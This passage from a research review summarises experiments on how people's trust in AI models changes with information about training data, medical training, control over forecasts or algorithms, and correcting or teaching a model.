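Chen and Sundar also showed some participants four of the AI's own classifications. In one version, the AI got both White faces right and both Black faces wrong. People who saw this version rated its competence about 3.6 out of 7 on average, however credible they had found the training data. Among people who saw no classifications, trust in its competence rose from 3.4 for those who found the data least credible to 5.6 for those who found it most credible. The other two kinds of trust still rose with credibility even among people who had seen the biased results, so they remained more willing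 to use the AI if they believed in its data. This suggests that a good impression of how people built a model can persist after evidence that the model works badly.

### AI described as medically trained

Patients often say they want health professionals involved in building an AI. In *Exploring the Acceptance and Opportunities of Using a Specific Generative AI Chatbot*, young people with chronic rheumatological conditions and their parents expected a chatbot designed with health professionals to be more accurate and reliable than ChatGPT. One participant was "way more inclined to trust" information from a specialist who deals with these illnesses every day. But nobody had built the chatbot yet, so participants were directly comparing an ideal product with ChatGPT.

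Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, found no such advantage when people read about one system at a time. In July 2025, they showed 1,502 US adults conversations in which someone asked for health advice, for example about chest discomfort. The advice supposedly came from a licensed human nurse, from ChatGPT or from an "AI nurse", described as a custom-trained AI designed to simulate a health professional using medical data. The researchers removed anyone who didn't correctly identify the source, so people missing the description can't explain the results.

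In the scenarios about cholesterol and chest discomfort, people rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice at 3.53 out of 5, ChatGPT's at 3.21 and the AI nurse's at 3.13. The difference between the two AI systems was not significant. This result is more informative than the feature-selection experiment, which also found no difference, because the sample was much larger. Based on the published standard errors, the AI nurse's true rating is unlikely to be more than about 0.06 points above ChatGPT's, and may well be lower. People were also no more likely to say that the patient should take the AI nurse's advice than ChatGPT's.

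Landrum and colleagues note that ChatGPT was familiar, while the AI nurse was new to everyone. This difference could have hidden a benefit of medical training, and a fairer comparison would use two unknown systems. The description also mentioned medical data but included no mention of help from a nurse or doctor. A company can train a chatbot on medical textbooks without employing clinicians, so the result is stronger evidence about specialised training than about human involvement.

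The advice itself mattered about as much as its source. Advice that matched common expectations scored 0.34 points higher than accurate advice that went against them, and this gap was wider for chest discomfort than for diet. The gap between the human nurse and the two AI systems was 0.32 to 0.40 points. Patients might not believe a recommendation that sounded wrong, even if cardiologists had built the model.

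People who were more sceptical of conventional medicine did seem to respond to the idea of an AI nurse. They rated its competence somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.18), but not ChatGPT's. The researchers suggest that these people may see AI as more neutral than medical institutions. If so, telling them that doctors had trained the AI could make them trust it less.

PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* describes research in which participants found even inaccurate AI answers as trustworthy as doctors' answers and reported a similar tendency to follow them, but still valued having a doctor involved in delivering the advice. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have told participants that doctors or therapists had trained an AI and then recorded whether the participants followed its advice.

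## End users who choose how a model is built

Most of these experiments varied what people learned about somebody else's work on a model. People may react differently when they have had a say in how the model is built themselves.

Users can have a say before or after the model is finished. Suppose a teacher uses a model to forecast how her pupils will rank on a maths test. If she chooses whether the model is a linear formula or a set of decision trees, or whether it uses last year's absences, she has process control. If the finished model puts a pupil at the 60th percentile, meaning ahead of 60% of students, and she is allowed to change that to the 64th, she has outcome control. Her choice of algorithm affects the forecast for every pupil, while changing 60 to 64 affects only one pupil's forecast and leaves the model as it was.

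Only process control makes the teacher one of the model's builders. But research on outcome control came first, and later research used its methods.

### Small changes to a finished model's forecasts

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people in a university laboratory to forecast how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test. Participants could earn up to $5 for accuracy. Most of them first chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or on a statistical model's, knowing that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

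Everyone had also read that the model was "put together by thoughtful analysts", but about two-thirds of the people who couldn't change its forecasts rejected it. This praise may have helped a little, though there is no way to tell because every group read it.

The size of the permitted change made little difference to how many people chose the model. In a second experiment, with 816 people from Mechanical Turk, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. When they could change them by up to 10 or up to 5 percentiles, 71% chose it, and 68% did when the limit was 2. Each group had about 200 people, so the true difference between limits of 10 and 2 could still be as large as 12 percentage points.

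Preferring an adjustable model is sensible, since anyone can leave its forecasts alone, but a limit of 2 percentiles leaves little room to improve them. Even if every adjustment went in the right direction, the model's average error would fall only from 17.5 to 15.5 percentiles. People with this limit moved the forecasts by an average of just 1.33 percentiles. The hope of better forecasts therefore seems a poor explanation for the rise from 47% to 68% in the share of people who chose the model.

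People apparently want some control over advice from any source they expect to make mistakes, whether it is an algorithm or a person. In a supplementary experiment, some participants could use a previous participant's forecasts instead of the model's. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose the model's from 46% to 69%.

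A third experiment tested what people do after they have used the model and seen its errors. Some of its 818 participants had to accept the model's forecasts for ten students, while others could adjust them. Those who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied. When everyone then picked a method for ten more students, 30% of those who had been able to adjust chose the model alone, compared with 12% of those who had not. Having had some control seems to have made people more willing to give it up. However, the people without control had made no forecasts of their own, so they never found out how bad theirs would have been.

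Limited control also did little harm to accuracy. In the second round, the average error was 24.5 percentiles for people who relied on their own forecasts, 20.3 for those who could change the model's forecasts as much as they liked, 18.2 for those who used the model alone, and 17.9 for those who could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles. Participants had picked these methods themselves, but the order makes sense, because most people forecast worse than the model and a limit keeps their forecasts close to the model's.

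### Choosing the algorithm or its inputs

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* (2023), Cheng and Chouldechova repeated the test of outcome control and added groups with process control. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Letting participants choose the training algorithm reduced their aversion to the model, but letting them change its inputs did not. Combining process and outcome control reduced aversion no more than either did alone.

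The result for inputs is surprising, because most people know far more about inputs than about algorithms. A layperson can have a view on whether absences predict test scores, but probably has none on whether decision trees suit the data better than a linear formula. If people valued process control because it let them put their knowledge into the model, changing the inputs should have been the more attractive option. Kornowicz and Thommes point out that inputs affect only what goes into a model, not how it processes the information. Their own participants, who chose a method for selecting inputs, didn't rely on the advice detectably more than others.

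Participants who can add or remove inputs have to consider how little nine facts about a student reveal, and may also notice what is missing. Choosing between two algorithms raises no such doubts and may leave participants feeling that they have picked the better one. This is speculation, but it would explain why choosing the algorithm, though a less informed choice, increased the model's popularity more than choosing the inputs did.

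A second kind of control added nothing, perhaps because a single choice already gives people as much control as they want, just as a limit of 2 percentiles worked about as well as a limit of 10. It may also be that most people who could be persuaded to use the model had already agreed to. This second reason probably isn't the full explanation, since more than 80% of people in every group in the third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues ended up using the model in some way.

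Process control might also partly replace outcome control. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews research on the software that companies use to forecast demand, and finds that letting people select and tune the model can make them more satisfied and less inclined to adjust its forecasts afterwards. People in these studies didn't always select the best model, but they were often good at avoiding the worst ones. So a company may benefit from process control even if trust stays the same.

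### Trouble repeating the original result

Cheng and Chouldechova only partly confirmed that outcome control reduces algorithm aversion. In a workshop version of their work, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, they discuss how hard it is to replicate such studies with online participants and conclude that involving users doesn't always increase reliance.

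Inattention may be one of the difficulties. In their third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues turned away 206 people, about one in six of those who started, for failing a simple reading check. The groups in these experiments differ by only a few sentences of instructions, so someone who skims those sentences can't respond to them.

A more recent replication succeeded. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people from Prolific to forecast how many bikes a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour. The model they could use was off by about 80 bikes on average, when average demand was 190. When participants could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 50 bikes, 74% chose to use it, compared with 51% when they couldn't change the forecasts.

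| Experiment | Forecast | Chose a fixed model | Chose an adjustable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, university laboratory | Test ranks | 32% | 73% to 76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Mechanical Turk | Test ranks | 47% | 68% to 71% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, supplementary experiment | Test ranks | 46% | 69% |
| Bohlen and colleagues, Prolific | Bike rentals | 51% | 74% |

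In all four experiments, about 70% to 75% of people accepted an adjustable model. The share who accepted a fixed one varied much more and was lowest in the original laboratory experiment, so the gain of more than 40 percentage points there probably overstates the general effect. The other three experiments suggest a gain of about 23 points, which is still large compared with any effect that experiments have found for labels about who built a model.

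### Control compared with transparency

Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether people would accept a model more readily if they could see how it worked. They used a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input:

forecast = baseline + f₁(temperature) + f₂(time of day) + f₃(humidity) + …

Each *f* is a curve that a person can look at. The curve for temperature, for example, shows how many rentals the model adds or subtracts at each temperature. Half of the participants saw the curves for all six inputs before choosing.

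Among people who had to choose whether to use the model, 64% of those who had seen the curves chose it, compared with 60% of those who hadn't. The difference wasn't significant, but with 180 people making the choice, the true effect could be anywhere from a decrease of about 11 percentage points to an increase of about 18. The result doesn't show that transparency has no effect, because participants saw the curves only once, before they knew they would have to decide anything, and nobody checked whether they had studied them.

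The result still contrasts with Ashoori and Weisz's ratings, in which the promise of information about training and testing had the largest effect. The information was different, though, since a temperature curve doesn't show who collected the data or how well the model did in tests. Rating a system highly for being open is also easier than staking a bonus on it.

Letting people change the model's forecasts sometimes improved accuracy. Only 68 of the 280 participants forecast better than the model, but 67 of those 68 had access to its predictions. Given a good forecast to start from, some people can spot errors they could not have avoided working alone.

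### Workers whose own forecasts entered the algorithm

In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm*, Kohei Kawaguchi ran a field experiment with workers who received an algorithm's advice while doing their normal jobs. He built the algorithm to recommend which drinks a company should stock in its vending machines. The company operates in the Tokyo area, according to a summary of his research from HKUST (2023).

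On average, the workers were reluctant to follow the recommendations, even though they had a financial incentive to increase sales. According to HKUST's (2022) summary of the experiment, they said this was mainly because following the recommendations meant more work. Extra work is a reason not to rely on the algorithm, but it has little to do with trust.

The workers became more willing to follow the algorithm once it used their own forecasts as an input. This gave them a mix of process control and outcome control. They influenced each recommendation through their forecasts, but they didn't choose the algorithm or decide what kind of inputs it should use.

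Part of the improvement could occur without any increase in trust. Suppose a worker expects a new tea to sell 30 bottles a week, and the algorithm predicts 50. If the system gives both forecasts equal weight, the result is 40, which is closer to the worker's own forecast. The worker may then follow the recommendation more often simply because there is less to disagree with. The reason may not matter to a company that only wants its machines stocked better, provided the workers' forecasts don't make the recommendations much worse.

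### A sense of control

The simplest explanation for these results is that people like to feel in control. This explains why tiny adjustments worked nearly as well as larger ones, and why a second kind of control added nothing. It also fits the first two experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which participants chose the model before adjusting any forecasts, so the prospect of control must have been enough.

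Other research suggests that the control needn't be real. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) cites two studies in which controls raised people's sense of control or power without changing what the system did. Real control can also improve people's opinion of a system. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), 116 people played a game alongside an AI partner and found it more predictable and more effective when they could set how it behaved.

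People can want some control over a model without wanting full control. *Who Controls the Conversation* (2026) surveyed people about system prompts, the standing instructions that steer a chatbot in every conversation. Most respondents (78.9%) wanted some influence over these instructions. But some found full control overwhelming, and one didn't want "to act as a developer for the AI" because they couldn't predict how their changes would affect its answers. An end user who has to choose among six unfamiliar training algorithms might well feel the same.

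The explanation doesn't easily account for why changing a model's inputs didn't reduce aversion, since that is also a form of control, and arguably a more meaningful one than moving a forecast by 2 percentiles. Perhaps people feel in control only when they can see that their decision affects the result. That would explain why changing inputs didn't help, but not why choosing an algorithm did, since the effect of that choice on any one forecast is just as hard to see.

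### Ownership through effort

People might also value a model because they put work into it. Psychologists call the general tendency the IKEA effect, after the furniture that customers assemble themselves. The effort supposedly creates psychological ownership, a feeling that something is "mine" even if someone else legally owns it.

People chose an adjustable model before they had adjusted anything, so effort can't explain that choice. Choosing a training algorithm also takes hardly any effort. Ownership could have contributed in the vending-machine experiment, where workers had to produce forecasts, but those workers complained about extra work.

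Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Interventions*, separated effort from fit in an experiment with 300 people who wanted to walk more, eat better or spend less time looking at screens. For 240 of them, a language model wrote a small app to help with the goal. All participants answered the same three questions about their interests and motivation, but the language model received the answers for only half of the apps. Independently of this, half of the 240 could ask for up to three revisions in ordinary language. The average ratings of ownership, from 1 to 5, were as follows:

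| | No revisions | Up to three revisions |
|---|---|---|
| App not tailored to the person | 2.88 | 2.80 |
| App tailored to the person | 3.49 | 3.16 |

When participants could not revise, tailoring raised ownership moderately (*d* = 0.42), even though it took no extra effort from them. The chance to revise had no detectable effect. In the tailored group, ownership was 3.49 without it and 3.16 with it, a difference that could easily be chance with 60 people per version.

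Among the people who could revise, the feeling of ownership fell with the number of revisions they asked for, from 3.49 after one to 3.08 after two and 2.57 after three. Making changes may not itself have caused the drop. Participants decided how often to revise, and those who started with a poor app had more reason to keep asking. The software also rebuilt the whole app after each request, without using the current version, so a revision could remove something the person liked.

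The benefit of tailoring needs confirmation, because the researchers compared many outcomes and treated this comparison as exploratory. They also cite an earlier study of AI-assisted writing that found the opposite: more influence over the text increased ownership, and personalisation alone did not. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that work creates attachment, because people with both tailored apps and revisions reported the most mental effort of any group but felt less ownership than people who only received a tailored app.

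### Fit with one's own thinking

The third explanation is that people accept a model when its reasoning resembles their own, which researchers call cognitive compatibility. The tailored apps offer some support for this, since people recognised their own motives in apps they hadn't designed. The vending-machine workers may likewise have seen their own judgment in the recommendations.

The evidence from transparent models is less favourable. Bohlen and colleagues chose bike rentals because most people understand how weather and time of day affect them. The curves should therefore have looked familiar, but seeing them made little difference. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* reports that at the fashion group Tapestry, staff who decide how many items to send to each shop were less averse to recommendations from a model they couldn't interpret than to those from one they could. People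 who can follow a model's reasoning may also notice where it differs from their own.

Of the three explanations, a sense of control has the best evidence, at least for outcome control. Fit may also contribute when a system contains a person's own forecasts or interests. The evidence on process control is too thin to tell the three explanations apart, because it rests mainly on one choice that helped and another that didn't.

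### Why ownership is not trust

A person can feel ownership of a model and still doubt it, because trust is about what they expect the model to do for them, not their relationship to it. For example, a doctor who chose the algorithm for a heart-disease model might be proud of the result but check every prediction because she knows she understood little about the choice.

Ahmed and colleagues didn't measure trust, but they asked people how likely they were to adopt the app. The highest average, 4.93 out of 7, was for a plain, fixed app rather than one a language model had written for the user. The differences weren't significant, so the fixed app may not be more attractive. But although people felt more ownership of the tailored app, this didn't make it the one they most wanted to use.

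Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *I wanted it to feel more personal*, asked 169 people why they had customised an AI system such as ChatGPT, for example by giving it lasting instructions. Customising changes how a finished model behaves without training it. Of the participants, 24% wanted a system they could trust more, and 10% wanted an extension of themselves. Several felt more confident in the answers because they had set the system's tone, values or sources. One compared the result to watching "your children succeed at hobbies and school".

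Others were unmoved by customising their AI, and one wrote that "beneath whatever shell I created, it's the same entity/system". The respondents were also unusually keen users, since the researchers screened out 858 of the 1,071 people who began the survey, mostly for not having customised an AI in a lasting way. Without a comparison group, the survey can't show that customising caused the trust respondents reported.

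Some of that trust may lack a good basis. One participant had told the AI to "double check and triple check" its answers against credible sources, but that instruction doesn't guarantee that the system checks, or checks well. Another complained that the AI kept flattering them despite instructions to stop. Skjuve and colleagues use the term "pseudo-autonomy" for an illusion of control over a system whose limits a company has set.

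Ownership may also change how people respond to errors. Skjuve and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Song and others in which people who had customised an AI felt more ownership and were more forgiving when it failed. This forgiveness might keep users from giving up after a few errors on a model that forecasts better than they do, but it would also prolong their reliance on one that performs worse.

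## End users who correct or teach a model

Users who correct a model's predictions have to find its mistakes first, whereas people can choose an algorithm or customise a chatbot without ever seeing it fail. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether correcting a model makes people trust it more or less.

### How feedback changes a model

The simplest kind of feedback is a new label, as when a doctor corrects the heart-disease model's prediction and the hospital retrains the model on the corrected record. Either the doctor or software can choose which predictions to check. In active learning, the software picks the records with the least certain predictions, because their labels add the most information. For example, labeling a patient with a predicted 51% chance of disease is more useful than labeling one with a predicted 99% chance.

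Users can also correct the reasons for a prediction. A model might identify sick patients correctly but rely on a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. In explanatory interactive learning, the software shows which parts of the image led to the prediction, and the user selects the parts that shouldn't count. The software can then create extra training examples in which those parts vary but the diagnosis stays the same, so that the model stops depending on them. With simple models, the software can adjust a feature's weight directly.

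*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) measured how much such feedback improves a model. The researchers trained a model on 16 emails to tell messages about hockey from messages about baseball, and it classified 76.5% of test emails correctly. Some participants then labelled 20 more emails. Others named the three most useful words in each email, and the researchers raised those words' weights by 20% for the right sport and lowered them by 20% for the other. After the experiment, the researchers applied each person's feedback separately. Labels raised accuracy to 83.6% on average, and words raised it to 86.2%.

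The same work improved a model trained on 200 emails much less, since it started at 94.4%. Labels added 0.7 percentage points and words added 1.4. A user who corrects a model that is already good may therefore see almost no change, even if the software uses every correction.

### Correcting boxes around faces

The main evidence that correcting a model lowers trust comes from Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*. They showed 90 photos, in three rounds of 30, to 153 people from Mechanical Turk. An AI system had supposedly drawn boxes around the human faces in the photos, but the researchers had made the boxes by hand and put errors into 18 of the photos. Some faces had no box, and some boxes were around things that weren't faces.

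All participants judged whether the system had got each photo right. About half also had to correct the errors by deleting boxes or drawing new ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds each time while it "updated". The other participants were told that their answers would go to the researchers at the end.

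In each group, the system's accuracy rose from 70% in the first round to 90% in the third for some people, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest. The researchers expected correction to increase trust if the system improved and to reduce it otherwise. They based this on studies of human groups, in which people trusted a decision process more when they had a say in it, but less when their input was ignored.

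In the experiment, people who corrected the boxes trusted the system less on average (*F* = 7.61, eta squared = 0.049). The gap was about 0.45 standard deviations, larger than the trainer effect in Ashoori and Weisz's ratings. The researchers found no sign that the gap depended on whether the system improved, but with only about 25 people for each combination of correction and accuracy, they could have missed a moderate benefit of seeing it improve. People who made corrections also thought the system was less accurate (*F* = 6.99, eta squared = 0.035), although everyone saw 18 errors.

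The participants did notice improvement. Among those who made corrections, people who saw accuracy rise agreed more strongly that the system used their input correctly than people who saw it stay the same. But the people who saw it rise still trusted the system less than those who had corrected nothing.

### Do corrections make errors more memorable?

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting errors makes them easier to remember. Users can move on quickly when they agree with the boxes, but fixing an error takes time and effort. Afterwards, they may remember the 18 errors more easily than the 72 correct photos, making the system seem worse than it was. The lower estimates of accuracy fit this explanation.

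The researchers also mention that people may have found the corrections a nuisance. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because nobody tested what participants remembered. Another experiment could do so by having people redraw the boxes on correct photos as well. If the work itself annoys people, this should lower trust further, but if they remember whatever they work on, it should make the system's successes more memorable and raise trust.

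A third possibility is that people who made corrections expected more from the system. They had heard that it was learning, so they might have been less forgiving when it missed another obvious face. The 2020 experiment couldn't test this, because the people who corrected the boxes were also the only ones who believed the system was learning.

### The examples that software picks for correction

Active learning could make a model look worse than it is, because it shows users the cases that are hardest for the model. *In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 605 people who thought they were training a system to recognise a breed of dog. Each person confirmed or changed the system's labels on 25 photos, then evaluated the supposedly updated system on another 25, chosen in the same way for everyone.

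The researchers based the system's confidence on how well people had classified the same photos in an earlier study. Some participants trained the system only on low-confidence photos, others only on high-confidence ones, and the rest on a mixture. During the evaluation, people who had trained it on low-confidence photos changed 22% of its labels, compared with 11% for the high-confidence group and 17% to 18% for those given a mixture. The low-confidence group rated their trust in each answer at 5.23 out of 7 on average, and the high-confidence group at 5.89. For people given a mixture, the order of the photos made little difference to how many labels they changed.

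The system was more likely to be wrong about the low-confidence photos, so people who trained on them saw more errors and had some reason to expect more. This can explain the effect without any bias in memory. If they made a mistake, it was treating a sample of hard cases as typical. A doctor who labels only the patients who are hardest for the heart-disease model to classify could make the same mistake, and knowing how the software chose those patients might help her avoid it.

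The lower trust in this experiment may have been appropriate. People's average confidence across the photos was about 78%, which suggests that the system mislabelled roughly a fifth of the evaluation photos. The group that changed only 11% of the labels may have relied on the system too much. The experiment also doesn't show that correction lowers trust, because everyone took part in the training and there was no group that only watched.

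### Correcting a system without believing that it learns

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) extended the 2020 experiment to separate the effect of making corrections from the effect of believing that the system learns. Its first experiment used the same photos and kept accuracy at 80% in every round. Participants either corrected the boxes or only marked each photo as right or wrong, and some people in each condition were told that the system was learning. The analysis covered 107 people. Two of the four groups came from the 2020 experiment, so this wasn't a fully independent replication.

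The researchers write in the abstract that feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy when there was an objectively correct answer. That describes the 2020 results, but the new analysis found no significant effect of correction on trust, and the effect on perceived accuracy narrowly missed significance (*F* = 3.71, *p* = 0.050). Correction had a significant effect only on perceived change. People who corrected the boxes perceived more of a change for the worse in the system than people who only marked errors (*F* = 3.95, *p* just below 0.05).

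Those two *F* values are almost equal, so they are not good evidence that correction affects perceived change but not perceived accuracy. The result for trust is also inconclusive, because if the true gap were still 0.45 standard deviations, an experiment of this size would miss it about a third of the time. The new experiment therefore weakens the case that correction lowers trust but does not refute it.

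Believing that the system was learning had no significant effect on any of the ratings. This is some evidence against the idea that people who made corrections in 2020 had higher expectations. But the belief wasn't strong, since people who were told that the system was learning gave an average rating of 4.71 out of 7 for whether it used their feedback correctly. A system that visibly learned might raise expectations more.

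Everyone, including people who only marked photos as right or wrong, tended to think the system became less accurate over the three rounds. Repeatedly noticing obvious errors may be enough to make a system seem worse, even to people who don't have to fix them.

### Facts and matters of opinion

Honeycutt and colleagues suspected that correction does more harm when the right answer is obvious. Anyone can see where a face is, so drawing a box around it only fixes a mistake. But people can reasonably disagree about which words best identify a text's topic, so choosing them may feel more like teaching the system to think as they do.

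In their second and third experiments, participants read 45 short passages from textbooks. A model classified each passage as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that had most influenced its decision. The researchers had made the model treat "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as signs of history, to give people something to correct. One group gave no feedback to the model, a second corrected the topic and rated the highlighted words, and a third also chose a better list of words. The model didn't learn from the feedback, although the researchers told both feedback groups that it did.

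Feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy among the 144 people from Mechanical Turk in the second experiment or the 94 computer science students in the third. In both experiments, people thought the model became more accurate over time, although its accuracy was 80% in every round. The third experiment varied the order of the passages, so a particular order can't explain this. The researchers suggest that people gradually came to accept the model's reasoning.

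The two tasks differ in much more than whether the feedback is a matter of opinion:

| | Photos | Textbook passages |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 90 | 45 |
| Number of errors | 18 | About 9 |
| Average length of session | 11 minutes | 19 and 24 minutes |
| What people saw | Boxes around faces | A topic and five influential words |
| Most detailed feedback | Deleting and drawing boxes | Choosing and ordering words |
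| Perceived accuracy over time | Fell | Rose |

Any of these differences could explain why one system seemed to get worse and the other better. The highlighted words may matter most, because they gave people a reason for some of the errors, which a box around a lamp doesn't do. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control how subjective the feedback was, and that the text task involved more explanation.

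There may be no difference in trust to explain, since the effect of feedback wasn't significant for the photos or the passages. The text experiments were also too small to rule out the effect found in 2020. If the true gap between two groups were 0.45 standard deviations, the second experiment would miss it about 40% of the time and the third more than half the time.

A cleaner test would use the same photos and change only the instructions. Some people could correct boxes around faces, while others adjusted boxes around whatever they found most interesting in each photo. The researchers could also blur some faces, because a question with a correct answer can still be hard to answer. For example, whether a patient has heart disease is a matter of fact, but a doctor may be unsure. Correcting the model might then feel quite different from correcting an obvious mistake.

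The email experiments by Smith-Renner and colleagues provide evidence against the subjectivity explanation. Whether an email is about hockey or baseball is a matter of fact, and participants identified the sport correctly 91% of the time. With the weaker model, however, both people who corrected or confirmed its labels and people who named important words trusted it more than people who gave no feedback. The experiment had 178 participants, more than any of the three in the 2026 paper.

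The timing of the questions may explain much of the contrast with the photo experiments. Smith-Renner and colleagues told participants that the model would use their feedback only after all 20 emails, then asked whether they would trust it to sort their boss's emails, without letting them see it perform again. When shown an email that the model had got wrong, 82% of people who had given feedback expected the model to get it right next time. Their trust may have been partly in an improved model they thought they had helped create. In the photo experiments, participants saw the results of each supposed update before they gave their ratings.

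Naming important words also lowered the weaker model's perceived accuracy compared with giving no feedback, even though it raised trust. This fits the idea that working on errors makes people notice them more. It also shows that people can rate a model's past accuracy lower while becoming more willing to trust it in future, so an experiment that measures only perceived accuracy could mislead readers about how feedback affects trust.

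With the stronger model, feedback had no clear overall effect on trust. But people who had to name important words without seeing which words the model was using trusted the model less than people who gave no feedback and saw no explanation. Perhaps being asked for detailed help made them suspect that the model had problems they couldn't see. The researchers recommend against asking users for this kind of feedback unless the system also explains its predictions.

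### Teaching without seeing mistakes

Users can also teach a model by supplying examples before it makes any predictions, so they have no errors to remember. In *How Mock Model Training Enhances User Perceptions of AI Systems*, Mahmood, Ajaykumar and Huang (2021) asked 35 people to label images for four AI agents that would supposedly assist a self-driving car, and showed them the training images for a fifth agent that was already trained.

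For two of the agents, participants picked out images of things the researchers named, such as stop signs and pedestrians. For one of these two, they also drew boxes around the objects. For the other two agents, participants decided for themselves which objects in each image mattered. They listed those objects for both agents and also drew boxes around them for one.

Of the 35 participants, 51% said they would trust the last agent most of the five. On a scale from 0 to 1, people felt 0.10 more comfortable with a car that used this agent than with one that used the already trained agent, and they rated the car 0.09 more capable. Listing objects without boxes raised comfort by only 0.02 and lowered rated capability by 0.02, so taking part was not enough by itself to make people think much better of an agent.

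Participants may have been judging the quality of the training data more than valuing their own involvement. An agent trained on precise labels for everything relevant should drive better than one trained on vague labels for a few kinds of object. People were also more confident that the last agent would recognise signs outside the researchers' list, which makes sense if they had labelled a wider range of things. In Chen and Sundar's experiment, label quality mattered about equally whether the participant or a crowd worker did the labelling. The driving study had no group that saw equally precise labels from a stranger, so we can't tell from it how much being the teacher adds.

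The study has other considerable limitations. It used a single question to measure which agent people trusted most, none of the agents learned anything, and nobody rode in a car. Each participant also trained all four agents, which may have made the differences in labelling more noticeable than they would be to someone who trained only one. Mahmood and colleagues suggest measuring trust through behaviour in future work.

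Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, randomly assigned people either to teach a virtual robot how to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting or to supervise it. Over 15 trials, the robot went from making frequent mistakes to making almost none. Teachers lost less trust at the start than supervisors did, and their trust in the robot's performance on additional tasks increased. They also gave themselves more credit for its improvement. These results held even when the robot was slow to learn.

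This result contrasts with the 2020 photo experiment, even though some people who corrected boxes there also saw steady improvement. One difference is that the face system was still wrong about 3 of the 30 photos in its best round, whereas the robot finished with hardly any errors. Good manners are also more a matter of opinion than the location of a face, so the result is compatible with the subjectivity explanation. People may also respond differently to a robot that seems to learn from them than to boxes on a screen. Chi and Malle controlled the robot's progress, so its improvement didn't depend on how well anyone taught it.

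Other research on robots suggests that people teaching a robot need to see what it has learned. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) concludes from recent studies that showing them this may increase their trust, and can also help them concentrate on the parts of a task the robot still has trouble with. In a doctoral thesis on teachable robots in education, Tarakli (2026) found that deeper involvement in teaching made people feel more invested, but that their opinion of the robot depended strongly on its transparency and behaviour. Similarly, the ownership people felt towards tailored apps didn't guarantee a better opinion of them.

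### Models that do learn from their users

No system in the photo, passage, dog, email and driving experiments learned from its users during the session. This was deliberate in the photo and passage experiments, because a system that learns becomes more accurate, and people may then trust it more because it is accurate rather than because they helped. But a fake update removes the most obvious reason to enjoy correcting a system, which is seeing a mistake disappear.

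Research with healthcare experts comes closer to real use. *An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI* (2024) describes software that lets experts adjust a prediction model by changing its training data, by hand or with automated help. The software then updates the model and its explanations. Across three studies, 174 healthcare experts evaluated the software.

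In *EXMOS* (2024), experts who used a system that let them change a model trusted its predictions more, and were more confident in them, when the system disclosed problems in the training data. One participant said that being able to configure the data gave them "more control over it". Seeing several kinds of explanation at once made the work feel more demanding but didn't reduce trust. These results concern what the system showed people while they changed the model, so they can't establish whether changing it increased trust.

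*Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (2025) compared manual and automated ways of improving the training data. The researchers measured experts' trust before and after the task. Experts with manual control produced a more accurate model than those who used the automated method, but the two groups' trust didn't differ significantly. Manual control may still increase trust slightly. Being involved at all may increase it more, which this comparison couldn't test because both groups took part in changing the model.

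No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared people whose corrections retrained a model with people who used the same improving model without correcting it. Researchers could do this by pairing participants, so that one person corrects the heart-disease model and the other sees the same patients, errors and improvements without contributing anything. Both would have the same evidence about the model's accuracy, so any average difference in trust would have to come from making the corrections. Letting some people choose when to correct the model would also test whether feedback does less harm when it is voluntary, as it usually is outside experiments.

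## How data scientists judge automated model building

Unlike healthcare experts, data scientists build models for a living, and software now does much of that work. Experiments and interviews since 2020 suggest that their trust in automatically built models often follows the models' quality no more closely than lay people's ratings do, even though data scientists are better at telling a good model from a bad one.

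### What people want to know before they deploy a model

Drozdal and colleagues defined trust as willingness to deploy a model built by automated methods. This is a stricter standard than agreeing that a process is trustworthy, but the participants in their three studies were all students, and none of them deployed a model.

In the first study, four graduate students in computer science spent half an hour with each of four commercial AutoML tools, building models from *Titanic* passenger records while thinking aloud. Each student preferred a different tool, but all four had trouble understanding what the tools were doing. One said, "I have no idea what was done to the data."

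The second study tested whether supplying some of the missing information would help. The researchers ran IBM's AutoAI on census data to produce four models for deciding on loan applications. Twenty students with experience of machine learning then each reviewed two packets of screenshots, one basic and one fuller, in random order. The basic packet included accuracy and other performance scores. The fuller packet added either charts of the input data or a diagram of how the software had created new features.

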